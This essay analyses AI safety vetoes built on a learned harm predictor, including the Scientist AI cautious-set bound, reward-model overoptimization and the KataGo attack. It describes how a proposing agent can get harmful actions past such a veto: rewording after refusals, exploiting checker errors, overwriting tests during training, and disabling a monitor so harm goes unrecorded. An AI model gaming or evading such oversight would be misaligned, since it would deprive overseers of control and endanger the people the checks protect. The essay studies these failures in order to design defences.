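In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued against AI systems in which one part, the actor, proposes plans to get the highest rating from another part, the grader. Suppose people want diamonds and build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. An actor that chooses plans only by their rating has no reason to prefer a plan that makes diamonds to one that merely makes the grader return a huge number. The better the actor searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that merely inflates the rating.

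They illustrate this with two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly inflates her rating of any plan that involves time near him, so the second child starts spending more time at the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in her judgment, while the first child has no use for them.

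Turner and Baker object equally to a system that searches all possible plans for the one with the highest expected utility. A large enough set of plans will include some that the utility function badly overrates, and searching for the maximum selects for those plans. They doubt that the Bayesian correction would help, because the search would also find flaws in the prior. They accept, however, that the optimizer's curse comes in degrees. For example, someone choosing among three research projects in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

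Their conclusion is about optimizing a grader, a term they apply to systems in which the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes. They say explicitly that the term doesn't cover every system that contains a grader. Programmers who write patches without regard to the veto are not optimizing the predictor's output, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them. The predictor may have the same blind spots as the mother in the story, but these programmers aren't searching for them.

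Two of their shorter remarks are more relevant to the veto. One concerns satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. They warn that a plan chosen at random from all those above a high diamond threshold might still involve building a malign superintelligence. A veto also accepts any plan that meets a threshold, but its threshold is on harm. Most ordinary plans meet that threshold, and in many settings so does doing nothing. Hardly any ordinary plan produces an enormous number of diamonds, so the plans that meet the diamond threshold are mostly extraordinary ones. In the limit P(H) / P(acceptance), P(acceptance) is therefore close to 1 for the harm threshold and close to 0 for the diamond threshold.

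This reply works only if the veto receives ordinary plans. Turner and Baker question that assumption in their remark on quantilizing, where they ask what the base distribution is and whether any fraction of it contains mostly good plans. They doubt that one does if the distribution treats all possible plans alike. The same doubt applies to a veto. A hospital can estimate from its records how often its programmers' patches cause outages, and it can test whether the predictor is calibrated on them. It has no such records for a new AI agent that is more capable than the programmers. Both limits on harm would still be true, but the hospital wouldn't know what numbers to put into them.

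They also consider adding an alarm that gives any suspicious plan the lowest possible rating, which amounts to a veto inside a maximizer. In their view this achieves little, because the alarm would have to be right about every plan the search could reach. The same objection applies to an agent that looks for the most effective patch that passes the veto, even though the agent lowers the predicted harm only as far as it has to.

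## How a proposer can find harmful actions that pass

In the example of a million possible actions, the veto misses 1 in 1,000 of the harmful ones. That rate applies when proposals are made without regard to the veto. The hospital's AI agent might instead rewrite a refused patch until it passes, choose the most useful action that the veto allows, or have been rewarded in training for proposing actions that pass. The predictor is the same in all these cases, but it evaluates different proposals.

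### Retrying after a refusal

An agent that is trying to make a harmful change can submit one variant after another. If the veto blocks each variant with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n variants passes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.5% for 5 variants, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Resubmitting an identical patch doesn't help if the predictor always gives the same answer to the same question, and variants of one idea tend to pass or fail together. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of automatic checkers for mathematical answers, found that each kind of bug in a checker lets through a recognizable type of wrong answer.

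Suppose the hospital's predictor recognizes every variant of 99 out of 100 harmful ideas but misses 10% of the variants of the remaining one. Its average miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. An agent that sticks to one idea, picked at random, succeeds at most 1% of the time, however often it tries. An agent that switches ideas after every refusal still has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries.

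Retrying can also be harmless. If the hospital's programmers draw each new proposal from the same mix and stop at the first one that passes, that one is harmful 1 time in 94,000, just as it would be without retries. Retrying is dangerous when an agent answers a refusal with another version of the same harmful action. The hospital may not be able to tell this from honest revision, because it sees only that the forecast dropped.

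### Choosing the most useful action that passes

An agent that can guess what the veto will allow may do all its searching beforehand and submit only one proposal. Of the million actions, 940,510 pass, and ten of those are harmful. If one of the ten serves the agent's goal better than anything else that passes, an agent that maximizes its goal will always pick it, even though a random choice almost never would.

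If usefulness is unrelated to harm, every action that passes is equally likely to be the most useful, so the chance that it is one of the ten harmful actions is again 1 in 94,000. Maximization then adds no risk on average, although an unlucky agent would make the same harmful choice each time it faced the same options. Maximization does add risk if harmful actions tend to be more useful. The table assumes that usefulness follows a normal distribution with the same spread for safe and harmful actions, and that the veto's misses are unrelated to usefulness.

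| Average lead of harmful actions in usefulness (standard deviations) | Chance that the most useful passing action is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 30% |

A random choice among the passing actions has a 0.001% chance of harm in every row. If harmful actions were less useful than safe ones, the maximizer would be safer than the random chooser.

Actions that serve a proposer's goal well are often also more likely to cause harm. Among the hospital's four original patches, the one most likely to close the hole was also the most likely to take the server down, because drastic changes have larger effects, both intended and harmful. A veto is also less necessary for harmful actions that serve nobody's goal, since few agents would propose them. In their 2024 simulation of exploding slot machines, Bengio and colleagues made an arm explode whenever its payout exceeded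 a limit. The arms that paid best were therefore also the most dangerous, and the agent favoured arms with high expected payouts. The researchers described this as a stand-in for cases where profit conflicts with safety.

The problem may also grow with the agent's ability. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does today, and if it acts at random, it may cause minor problems, but even writing a change that somebody will accept takes competence. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The proof concerns an agent without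 a veto. A veto supplies some of the missing information by ruling actions out, but the same reasoning suggests that a capable search would end up choosing a harmful action that the veto does not rule out.

### Training on past decisions

Developers might train the agent on the veto's past decisions, because an agent whose proposals keep getting vetoed is slow and annoying. The result depends on what the training rewards.

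Suppose they train the agent only to imitate proposals that passed. If it imitates them perfectly, 1 in 94,000 of its proposals is harmful, compared with 1 in 100 before. The veto misses all of these harmful proposals, so its false-pass rate on this agent is 100%, although neither the predictor nor the threshold has changed. The hospital is no safer than before, because 1 in 94,000 was already the rate of harm among accepted actions.

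Reinforcement learning can do worse because it makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Suppose the ten missed actions earn higher rewards than the safe ones, and each round of training doubles their odds relative to the safe ones. They still make up only about 1% of what passes after ten rounds, but more than half after 17.

Training runs with imperfect automatic checkers show how this happens in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models learned from such checkers. In the experiment closest to training on a veto, a judge answered only yes or no to solutions of math problems. The model's performance collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers and the model converged on them within about 170 training steps. In another experiment, a judge could be fooled by certain stock opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs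 turned into one such phrase.

The other five runs with the yes-or-no judge did not collapse. The review's explanation is that an error in the checker does damage only if the model can reach it during training. A small share of cheating examples in the training data may be enough to help a model reach such an error. In an experiment where models could overwrite the tests that graded them, two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance levelled off. Six other models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

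A better judge would reject an exploit as crude as an empty answer. Its remaining errors would be rarer and harder to find, but a more capable agent would find more of them.

### Calibration under search

A proposer can find harmful actions that pass because the predictor's calibration holds for a distribution of questions, and search changes that distribution. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the predictor's accuracy by comparing its answers with those of the ideal posterior. They count an answer as overconfident if it is much closer to 0% or 100% than the posterior's. At a tolerance of 1%, for example, a forecast of harm below 0.5% is overconfident if the posterior gives more than 1%. They claim that with enough training, the share of questions with overconfident answers shrinks towards zero when each question is weighted by how often it comes up in use.

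They say the predictor may still give overconfident answers to rare questions, just as an established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach untested conditions. An agent that searches through possible actions can ensure that the predictor is asked only such a question.

In principle, the definition covers this case, because the distribution is whatever the system faces in use, including questions from a searching agent. But the claim assumes that the predictor gets close to the posterior on that distribution, and search makes this assumption much harder to satisfy. If the agent adapts to each improved version of the predictor, the distribution changes too. The share of overconfident answers may then not shrink at all, because even if the predictor is wrong on only one remaining question, the agent may submit only that question. Bengio and colleagues had already listed this as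 an open problem in their 2024 paper, asking how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

Search also affects an intuition behind the 2026 safety argument, which is that a predictor is unlikely to make many coordinated errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly passed 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them together would be 10 to the power of −20,000. (They offer this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.)

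Suppose the chatbot itself wants to do the harm, and rewords each harmful reply until it passes. If each wording has the same 1% chance of passing, the chatbot needs 100 tries per reply on average, or about a million in total. A busy chatbot service could make that many. The predictor's errors are still uncoordinated, but the chatbot now coordinates the harmful replies. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about goals that arise inside the predictor.

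Bengio and colleagues expect separating claims from facts to provide some protection. The hospital's agent can't lower a risk forecast merely by asserting that its patch is safe, because the predictor would treat the assertion like any other claim. But this doesn't help if the agent describes the patch accurately and the predictor underestimates its risk.

### Experiments with learned scorers

The standard experiment on optimizing against a learned scorer comes from *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They needed to know the true quality of a language model's outputs, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels and then optimized the outputs for a proxy's score. They did this either by picking the best of N samples or by training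 the language model with reinforcement learning, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. With both methods, the gap between the proxy score and the gold score showed how far the optimization was exploiting the proxy's errors.

At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Past a certain point it levelled off or fell while the proxy score kept rising. The experimenters measured the strength of the optimization by the Kullback-Leibler divergence K, which expresses how far the optimized outputs have moved from the ones the model would normally produce. The gold score initially grew like √K. For the best of N samples,

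K = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.0 for 8,192.

The point at which the gold score turns down depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how. They prove that if a proxy has learned from M comparisons between pairs of outputs, the true gain from optimizing cannot exceed

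σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the fraction of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), more search cannot raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

They then ran a larger version of the earlier experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the search picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. As predicted, the highest gold score the search could reach grew like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

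The more worrying consequence for a veto is that the data it needs grows with the size of the search. Since K is roughly ln N, searching through a thousand times as many candidates requires something like a thousand times as many comparisons. An agent can generate that many more patches by running for longer, but a hospital can't easily collect that many more examples of patches that caused outages.

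The severity of the problem depends on the checker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared a learned checker of computer programs with one that runs them. With a single sample, the average true score was 0.079 for both. When the search picked the best of 2,048 programs, the average reached 0.831 with the checker that ran them. With the learned checker, it peaked at around 512 programs and then fell to 0.104, although the scores that checker gave kept rising.

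An action needs only a forecast below the threshold to pass a veto, so the results of best-of-N sampling apply best to agents that are trained to get low forecasts, or that see the forecasts and try to lower them. The results still show that tests on ordinary proposals are a poor guide to how a scorer behaves under search. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, makes the same point about the usual accuracy figures, which come from candidates that were not optimized against the checker.

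### What the defences cost

The predictor in the 2026 design can produce a forecast immediately, or more slowly by generating possible explanations and averaging over them. A guardrail could reserve the slow method for doubtful cases. If the slow method takes 100 times as much computing and the guardrail uses it on 5% of proposals, the total computing is about six times that of quick forecasts alone. But it is hard to know which cases are doubtful. If the ten missed actions have forecasts of 0.01%, they won't look doubtful, and these are the actions a search tends to find. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, estimating the predictor's error separately, so that the threshold could be stricter where the predictor is unreliable. That estimate would also come from a learned system, and an agent could search for actions on which both are wrong.

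The game of Go gives some idea of how much deliberation helps. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attackers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. This is also evidence against the idea that a guardrail is safe if it is as capable as the agent, since KataGo was by any ordinary measure the much stronger player.

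When someone finds a harmful action that passes, the developers can retrain the predictor on it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tried this with the learned checker. In each round, the experimenters ran the checker's 32 highest-scoring programs out of 512 to see whether they worked, then retrained it on the results. The true score of the programs it selected rose from 0.154 to 0.306, while the score for a checker that wasn't retrained fell to 0.125. The measured drift between the checker's scores and the true scores shrank by only 26%. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues also found that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization but helps less with each round.

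Fixing gaps in the guardrail requires a reliable way to check which actions are harmful. The hospital can try a patch on a copy of its server, but nobody can safely try out an action that might end human oversight of AI. In the Scientist AI proposal, the guardrail can fix gaps while the system is running by generating its own explanations and artificial examples around a suspicious case. This avoids real accidents, but the examples are only as good as the theories behind them. If the predictor has no theory in which an old billing program depends on the deleted function, it won't generate an example of that dependency.

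Learning from real accidents as they happen would also conflict with the 2026 design, which forbids feeding the consequences of the predictor's answers back into the current training run. Those consequences may enter only as ordinary records in the data for a later run. Until then, the hospital would need a hand-written rule to block the action. Adding such rules makes the checks stricter, which tends to block more safe actions as well.

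A small limit on retries loses few safe actions if the veto rarely blocks them. With the 5% false-block rate from the example and independent errors, allowing one retry cuts the share of safe actions lost from 5% to 0.25% and raises the chance that a harmful action passes from 0.1% to 0.2%. If a very cautious veto blocks half of all safe actions, it takes ten tries to cut the share lost to 0.1%, and ten tries raise the chance that a harmful action passes to 1%.

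The limit also has to apply to the combined total of all versions of a proposal, whichever copy of the agent submits them. If a thousand copies each get five tries at the same harmful change, they have 5,000 tries in total, and if the errors are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Someone therefore has to decide when two proposals count as versions of the same one, and a broad definition will stop honest agents from fixing their mistakes. A limit also doesn't stop an agent that searches in private and submits only once.

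**Keeping the veto out of training.** An agent that is never rewarded for passing the veto is less likely to learn its weaknesses. Deleting the refusals from the training data isn't enough to achieve this. If the agent is rewarded for closing the security hole, and the veto blocks some patches, the reward still depends on the veto's decisions. The developers would have to train the agent without the veto, presumably in a simulated hospital where it can do no damage. The agent would then start work without having learned what the veto tends to allow, so the veto would refuse more of its proposals and people would wait longer for patches. It might still learn this in use if it keeps a record of its refusals.

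Developers can also leak information. The FAR.AI essay points out that if they use a check to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings, they are selecting for agents that pass. It compares this to researchers tuning their systems to do well on a particular test set. A check run only once, at the end, is much harder to exploit because the agent can't learn by trial and error, though an agent with long-term goals might still try to fool it.

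As a compromise, *No Free Checker* proposes training a system on one checker and then scoring its results with several others it wasn't trained on. A system that really improved should do well with all of them. The hospital could train the agent on one predictor and use another for the veto. The agent would still get its training signal, but the hospital would have to pay for two predictors, and if both learned from the same data, they would probably miss some of the same harms.

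**A less goal-driven proposer.** The most direct way to reduce the search is to use an agent that searches less. According to the FAR.AI essay, systems that learn by imitating people have little incentive to exploit a check, while systems that learn from a reward model have a high incentive. If the hospital's agent proposes patches much as the programmers would, the limits on harm for a fixed source apply again. Marklund and colleagues similarly conclude from their proof that, under its conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. However, a hospital would have to find that amount before anything went wrong.

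According to the FAR.AI essay, imitation limits performance to around the human level. An agent that imitates the hospital's programmers may work faster than they do, but it would seldom write a patch that they couldn't have written themselves.

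## Estimating harm cautiously when several theories fit the data

Besides limiting the agent, another way to protect a veto is to change the number it compares with the threshold. So far this number has mostly been an average over theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues (2024, presented at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference in 2025) instead use the estimate of a pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. They prove that, under certain conditions, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

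### A committee in which one member is right

The paper begins with a committee of wise people whose theories about the world all fit the data equally well. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging their estimates of an action's risk with equal weights works well if most members agree with the correct one. But suppose nine members put the risk at 0.1% and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 40%. The average is about 4%, a tenth of the true risk. Since nobody knows which member is right, only the highest estimate is sure not to be too low.

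In practice, theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues take each theory's posterior probability into account. The difficulty is deciding how implausible a theory must be before the guardrail may ignore it.

Suppose the hospital's agent has written a patch for the server that sends out appointment reminders. An outage there matters less than on the booking server, so the hospital tolerates a risk of 5%. Three theories fit the data (the numbers are again invented):

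| Theory | Posterior | Chance of an outage with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patch affects nothing else | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2. The patch sometimes makes a restart fail | 25% | 2% |
| 3. An old program needs a function that the patch removes | 5% | 60% |

The average is 3.6%, so a veto based on the average allows the patch. If theory 3 is true, the actual risk is 60%.

A posterior-weighted average risk of at most C guarantees only that the true risk is at most C divided by the true theory's posterior probability. If C and that probability are both 5%, the limit is 100%, so the veto could allow a patch that is certain to cause an outage.

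If the posteriors are correct, the average is accurate, so about 3.6% of patches in situations like this one cause an outage, and a hospital that tolerates 5% can reasonably install them. But an agent that is trying to cause harm and has information the predictor lacks can search for actions that are dangerous only under a theory that is true but has a low posterior probability. Forecasts that are right on average over many cases also offer little reassurance when the harm is irreversible.

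### Independent data

In the simplest version of the result, all observations are independent draws from one fixed source. The predictor has a finite or countable list of theories, no two of which describe the same source. The true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, the true theory's posterior approaches 100% as data accumulate, and from some point on it stays higher than the posterior of any other theory.

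For example, suppose the server's monitor raises a warning on 10% of nights, as the true theory predicts, while a rival theory predicts 20%. Every quiet night multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and every warning halves them. Quiet nights are nine times as common as warnings, so the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 0.037 per night on average. Starting from even odds, the odds typically favour the true theory by about 39 to 1 after 100 nights and about 1,500 to 1 after 200.

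The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its harm estimate, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm estimate. For the reminder server, the products are 0.07%, 0.5% and 3%. Theory 3 has the largest product, so the guardrail uses its harm estimate of 60% and blocks the patch.

The proof that this estimate is eventually high enough takes two lines. The chosen theory has the largest product, so

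posterior(chosen) × harm(chosen) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true).

Once the true theory has the highest posterior, posterior(chosen) is at most posterior(true), so the inequality can hold only if harm(chosen) is at least as high as harm(true).

The weakness is that the theorem guarantees the true theory will take the lead but not when, and nobody can tell from the posteriors whether it already has. Until it does, the rule can fail by lowering its estimate of harm when one theory predicts a higher chance of harm. Suppose theory 2 gave the patch a 15% chance of causing an outage instead of 2%. Its product would be 3.75%, the largest of the three, so the guardrail would use 15% instead of 60%. The hospital's veto would still block the patch, but a veto with a threshold of 20% would now let it through.

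Much later, when the true theory has almost all of the posterior probability, the average is also nearly right. The rule is therefore most useful in between, when the true theory is the most probable but others still have substantial probability.

### Data that depend on earlier actions

Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic. What the hospital observes depends on which patches the agent proposed and which ones the veto allowed. If two theories disagree only about patches that the veto always blocks, no observation will change the odds between them, and the true theory could stay at 5% forever.

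Without independence, the true theory's posterior may never approach 100%, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1,

posterior(true) ≥ δ × prior(true) at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the true theory has a prior of 20%, for example, the chance that its posterior ever drops below 0.2% is at most 1%.

The proof follows the reciprocal, 1/posterior(true). By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies this number by

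(average probability of the observation over all theories) / (its probability under the true theory),

where the average uses the current posteriors as weights. To find the expected value of this fraction, one multiplies it by the true probability of each possible observation and adds up the results. The true probability cancels the denominator, which leaves a sum of average probabilities, and that sum cannot exceed 1. So the reciprocal does not rise on average.

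Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a stock has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its purchase price. Otherwise an investor could make money on average by buying it and selling if it reached that price.

The paper also shows that this limit can't be improved much in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10% and gives the first observation a probability of 1%, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 100%. If the observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.11%. If the two theories make the same predictions about everything afterwards, the posterior stays at 0.11% no matter how much more data arrives.

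### The cautious set

This limit tells the guardrail which theories it can afford to ignore. The guardrail ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and keeps the nth theory if

posterior(n) ≥ α × [posterior(1) + … + posterior(n)].

The guardrail uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps, which form the cautious set. For the reminder server with α = 0.1, it keeps theory 2, whose 25% probability is more than a tenth of the 95% that theories 1 and 2 have together. It drops theory 3, whose 5% is less than a tenth of the total for all three. With α = 0.04, it keeps all three.

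The main theorem of the paper requires that

α < δ × prior(true).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always in the cautious set, so the highest harm estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk. The limit on how far the posterior can fall means that, with that probability, the true theory's posterior stays above α. The guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α, because the posteriors in the brackets never add up to more than 100%.

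The same proof would work for a plain cutoff at α, but the cutoff could leave the guardrail with no theories to use. If a thousand theories had a posterior of 0.1% each, a cutoff of 1% would remove them all. The cautious set always contains at least the top-ranked theory. It also never contains more than 1/α theories, because the lowest-ranked theory in the set has at least a fraction α of the set's total posterior, and each of the others has at least as much.

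The rules disagree about the patch for the reminder server:

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision at C = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 3.6% | allows |
| Theory with the largest posterior × harm | 60% | blocks |
| Cautious set with α = 0.1 | 2% | allows |
| Cautious set with α = 0.04 | 60% | blocks |

With α = 0.1, the cautious set gives a lower harm estimate than the average because it excludes theory 3, which the average includes at 5% weight. The name "cautious" is therefore misleading unless α is small enough.

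How small α must be depends on the priors. If each of the three theories had a prior of one third, the theorem would bound the failure probability at just over 30% with α = 0.1, and just over 12% with α = 0.04. To lower that bound to 1%, the hospital would need an α below 0.33%, and any theory with a posterior of 0.33% could then block a patch on its own.

The paper also gives a bound that doesn't need the cautious set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ × prior(true). For the reminder server, with δ = 5% and a prior of one third, it limits the risk only to 180%, which is uninformative because the risk can't exceed 100% anyway. Bengio and colleagues prefer the cautious set for this reason, although it is much harder to compute.

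The theorem's guarantee covers all times and all actions. If the true theory stays in the set, the agent can make a million proposals, or search through a million actions in private, without finding one whose true risk is above the highest estimate. A calibrated average doesn't give this protection, because its calibration depends on the mix of proposals, which the agent can change. The guarantee only limits risk, so an allowed patch can still cause an outage with a probability of up to 5%.

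*CIVeX* (2026), a method for checking the actions of language-model agents, applies similar reasoning to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. It executes an action only if the lower confidence bound on the action's benefit is at least zero under every candidate graph. The method assumes that one of these graphs is true, so a harmful action can pass only if the bound under the true graph is too optimistic. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, the chance of executing a harmful action is at most 5%, however many graphs there are. If approval under any one of ten graphs were enough, each bound would need an error rate of at most 0.5% to guarantee the same limit.

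### Maximization over theories

The optimizer's curse also applies to both of the paper's rules, because each takes a maximum, either the largest product or the highest harm estimate. Suppose the true risk of a patch is 2%, and ten equally plausible theories estimate it with independent errors whose standard deviation is half a percentage point. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 2.8%.

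An overestimate here makes the veto more likely to block a patch, unlike the same error in a search over actions. The hospital may lose a safe patch, but the error won't let a dangerous one through.

The agent can still search for an action whose highest harm estimate is too low. But that action has to look safe under every theory in the set, so it is harder to find than one that only has to look safe on average.

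But the guardrail errs toward blocking only if it finds the most pessimistic theory. If the search stops before then, the estimate is too low. For example, if the guardrail evaluates only theories 1 and 2, its estimate is 2% and it allows the patch.

### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

The theorem's guarantee applies to the theory that generates the data, which is a problem if the agent can tamper with the data. The correct reading of H, "the server is down", and its rival, "the monitor records the server as down", are separate theories here. As long as the monitor works, they predict the same data, so the odds between them stay at their prior values.

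If the monitor fails, the correct theory becomes less probable. Suppose the priors favour it by 2 to 1, and the agent disables the monitor. The server then goes down and patients complain, but the record shows no outage. The correct theory might give such a record a probability of 1%, while the other theory gives it nearly 100%. One such night changes the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of the correct theory to 50 to 1 against it. The predictor would then have misleading evidence that disabling the monitor is a good way to prevent outages.

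Bengio and colleagues therefore aim to stop the first act of tampering. If α is small enough, the cautious set very probably contains both theories while the monitor works. If tampering counts as harm under the correct theory, the maximum harm estimate in the set is high for any action that would disable the monitor, so the guardrail blocks it. The monitor keeps working, both theories remain in the set, and the same reasoning applies to the next attempt.

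With odds of 2 to 1, an average would also block the tampering, since the correct theory has two thirds of the weight. But if the priors favoured the other theory by 99 to 1, an action that is certain to be harmful under the correct theory and harmless under the other would have an average risk of only 1%. The hospital's 5% threshold would allow it. The cautious set could still block it if α were small enough.

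This defence works only against tampering that needs the guardrail's approval. A power cut or a careless technician can disable the monitor without any action going to the guardrail for review, and the correct theory then loses probability in the same way.

### When the true theory is missing

All of these results assume that the true theory is on the list. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong if it isn't. Someone tosses a fair coin, but the predictor considers only two theories, such as a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of heads. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds at about 10 to the power of 17 in favour of one of the wrong theories. Later, the odds will favour the other theory just as strongly. The predictor never settles on either theory,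 even with unlimited data and correct calculations.

If only one of the two wrong theories predicted harm, the veto would alternate between blocking and allowing the same action. A cautious set with any ordinary α wouldn't help, because at these odds it contains only the theory that is currently most probable.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the 2024 paper, argues that assuming the list contains the true theory makes the safety argument circular. To know that the assumption holds, people would have to check that the predictor models the world correctly wherever harm could arise, which, according to the note, is the safety problem that the bound was supposed to solve. The objection is strong for an AI system that may act anywhere but weaker for a single server, where engineers could list the installed programs and find out which functions they use.

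Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data, the posterior concentrates on whichever theories are closest to the truth. If the monitor's true warning rate is 10.04% and the list contains only multiples of 0.1%, the predictor will settle on 10% and lose very little accuracy. The note therefore overstates the problem when it says that there is no "graceful degradation" without the true theory.

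However, "closest" refers to how well a theory predicts the data, and a theory can do that well but predict harm badly. A theory that leaves out the old program could predict a thousand ordinary nights almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the one patch that removes the function. The proof would then bound the risk that the closest theory predicts, but the true risk could be much higher.

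Bengio and colleagues keep the assumption in their 2026 design, arguing that the predictor can express a wide enough range of theories to justify it. Theories can be written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so the predictor should be able to express every known scientific model. The prior gives every theory some probability.

This is a reasonable answer to whether the true theory is on the list, but it creates a problem for the cautious set. The prior falls exponentially with description length, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, about one sentence of text, might have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For δ = 1%, the 2024 theorem would then require an α below about 10⁻³⁰³. With α that small, the set can include theories that predict disaster after almost any action.

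The theorem describes a worst case, in which the true theory's posterior falls well below its prior. Usually the data raise the posterior instead. In the paper's slot-machine simulation, when α was large, the highest estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. A hospital could therefore use a larger α and probably still avoid underestimating the risk, but the theorem would not guarantee this.

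The hospital also can't work out the largest safe α, because it doesn't know which theory is true. With a short list of theories, it can use the lowest prior. An infinite list has no lowest prior, so the hospital has to guess. Suppose it guesses that the true theory has a prior of at least 10% and sets α just below 0.1% for a failure probability of 1%. If the true prior is only 0.1%, this α meets the requirement only for failure probabilities close to 100%, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

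Solving another of the paper's open problems might make this easier. People who worry about a risky decision describe something that could go wrong, such as "an old program might still need this function", rather than a complete theory of the world. If someone could prove a similar bound for these partial explanations, no single theory would have to be right about everything. The paper suggests this possibility but doesn't prove such a bound.

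### When nobody can compute the posterior

The slot-machine simulation needed only 1,024 theories, so a computer could update all of them exactly. If the risk of a patch depended on 300 yes-or-no facts about the hospital's software, there would be about 10^90 combinations.

Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate posteriors quickly when the guardrail needs them. In his August 2024 post, Bengio says these estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, even with limited data. He sees this as an advantage because more computing could improve safety, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios more powerful AI makes things worse. But more computing would only bring the network closer to the posterior, which can still be far from the truth if the data are scarce or the list of theories is incomplete.

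The cautious set is harder to approximate than the posterior. The paper suggests sampling theories. If the guardrail draws theories at random according to their posteriors, it has a 77% chance of missing theory 3 in five draws and a 0.6% chance in 100. For a theory with a posterior of 0.33%, it needs about 1,400 draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%. The guardrail would have to repeat this for each new situation, and missing a theory can lower the highest estimate but never raise it. A search aimed at theories that predict a high probability of harm would need fewer draws, but Bengio and colleagues list finding an efficient way to do this as an open problem.

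The 2026 design averages over theories rather than taking the maximum, and people set the threshold conservatively to allow for errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exact posterior is intractable in general and leave measuring the approximation's error to future work. If the hospital knew the network was always within one percentage point of the posterior, it could block patches at 4% instead of 5%. The patch for the reminder server, at 3.6%, would still pass. The one-point margin covers the difference between the network and the posterior, but not the possibility that theory 3 is true.

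An average can give the same protection as the cautious set if the threshold is low enough. If the true theory's posterior is at least 0.33%, an average below 0.017% guarantees that the true risk is below 5%. Such a threshold would block many actions, including the reminder patch even if theory 1 were certain.

The theorems assume a predictor that can weigh all plausible theories and calculate the harm that follows from each. A common objection to the whole approach is that obtaining such a predictor is the hard part. The 2024 paper shows what a guardrail could do with good posteriors and lists estimating them among the unsolved problems.

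Other work in this area has the same gap. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) starts from a universal Bayesian prior, which covers a very broad range of theories, and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that optimizing is risky. The paper proves that the agent's optimizing will not cause any given simply describable event before a mentor has caused it, but leaves computable approximations to future work. A broader prior is more likely to include the true theory, but it makes the calculation harder.

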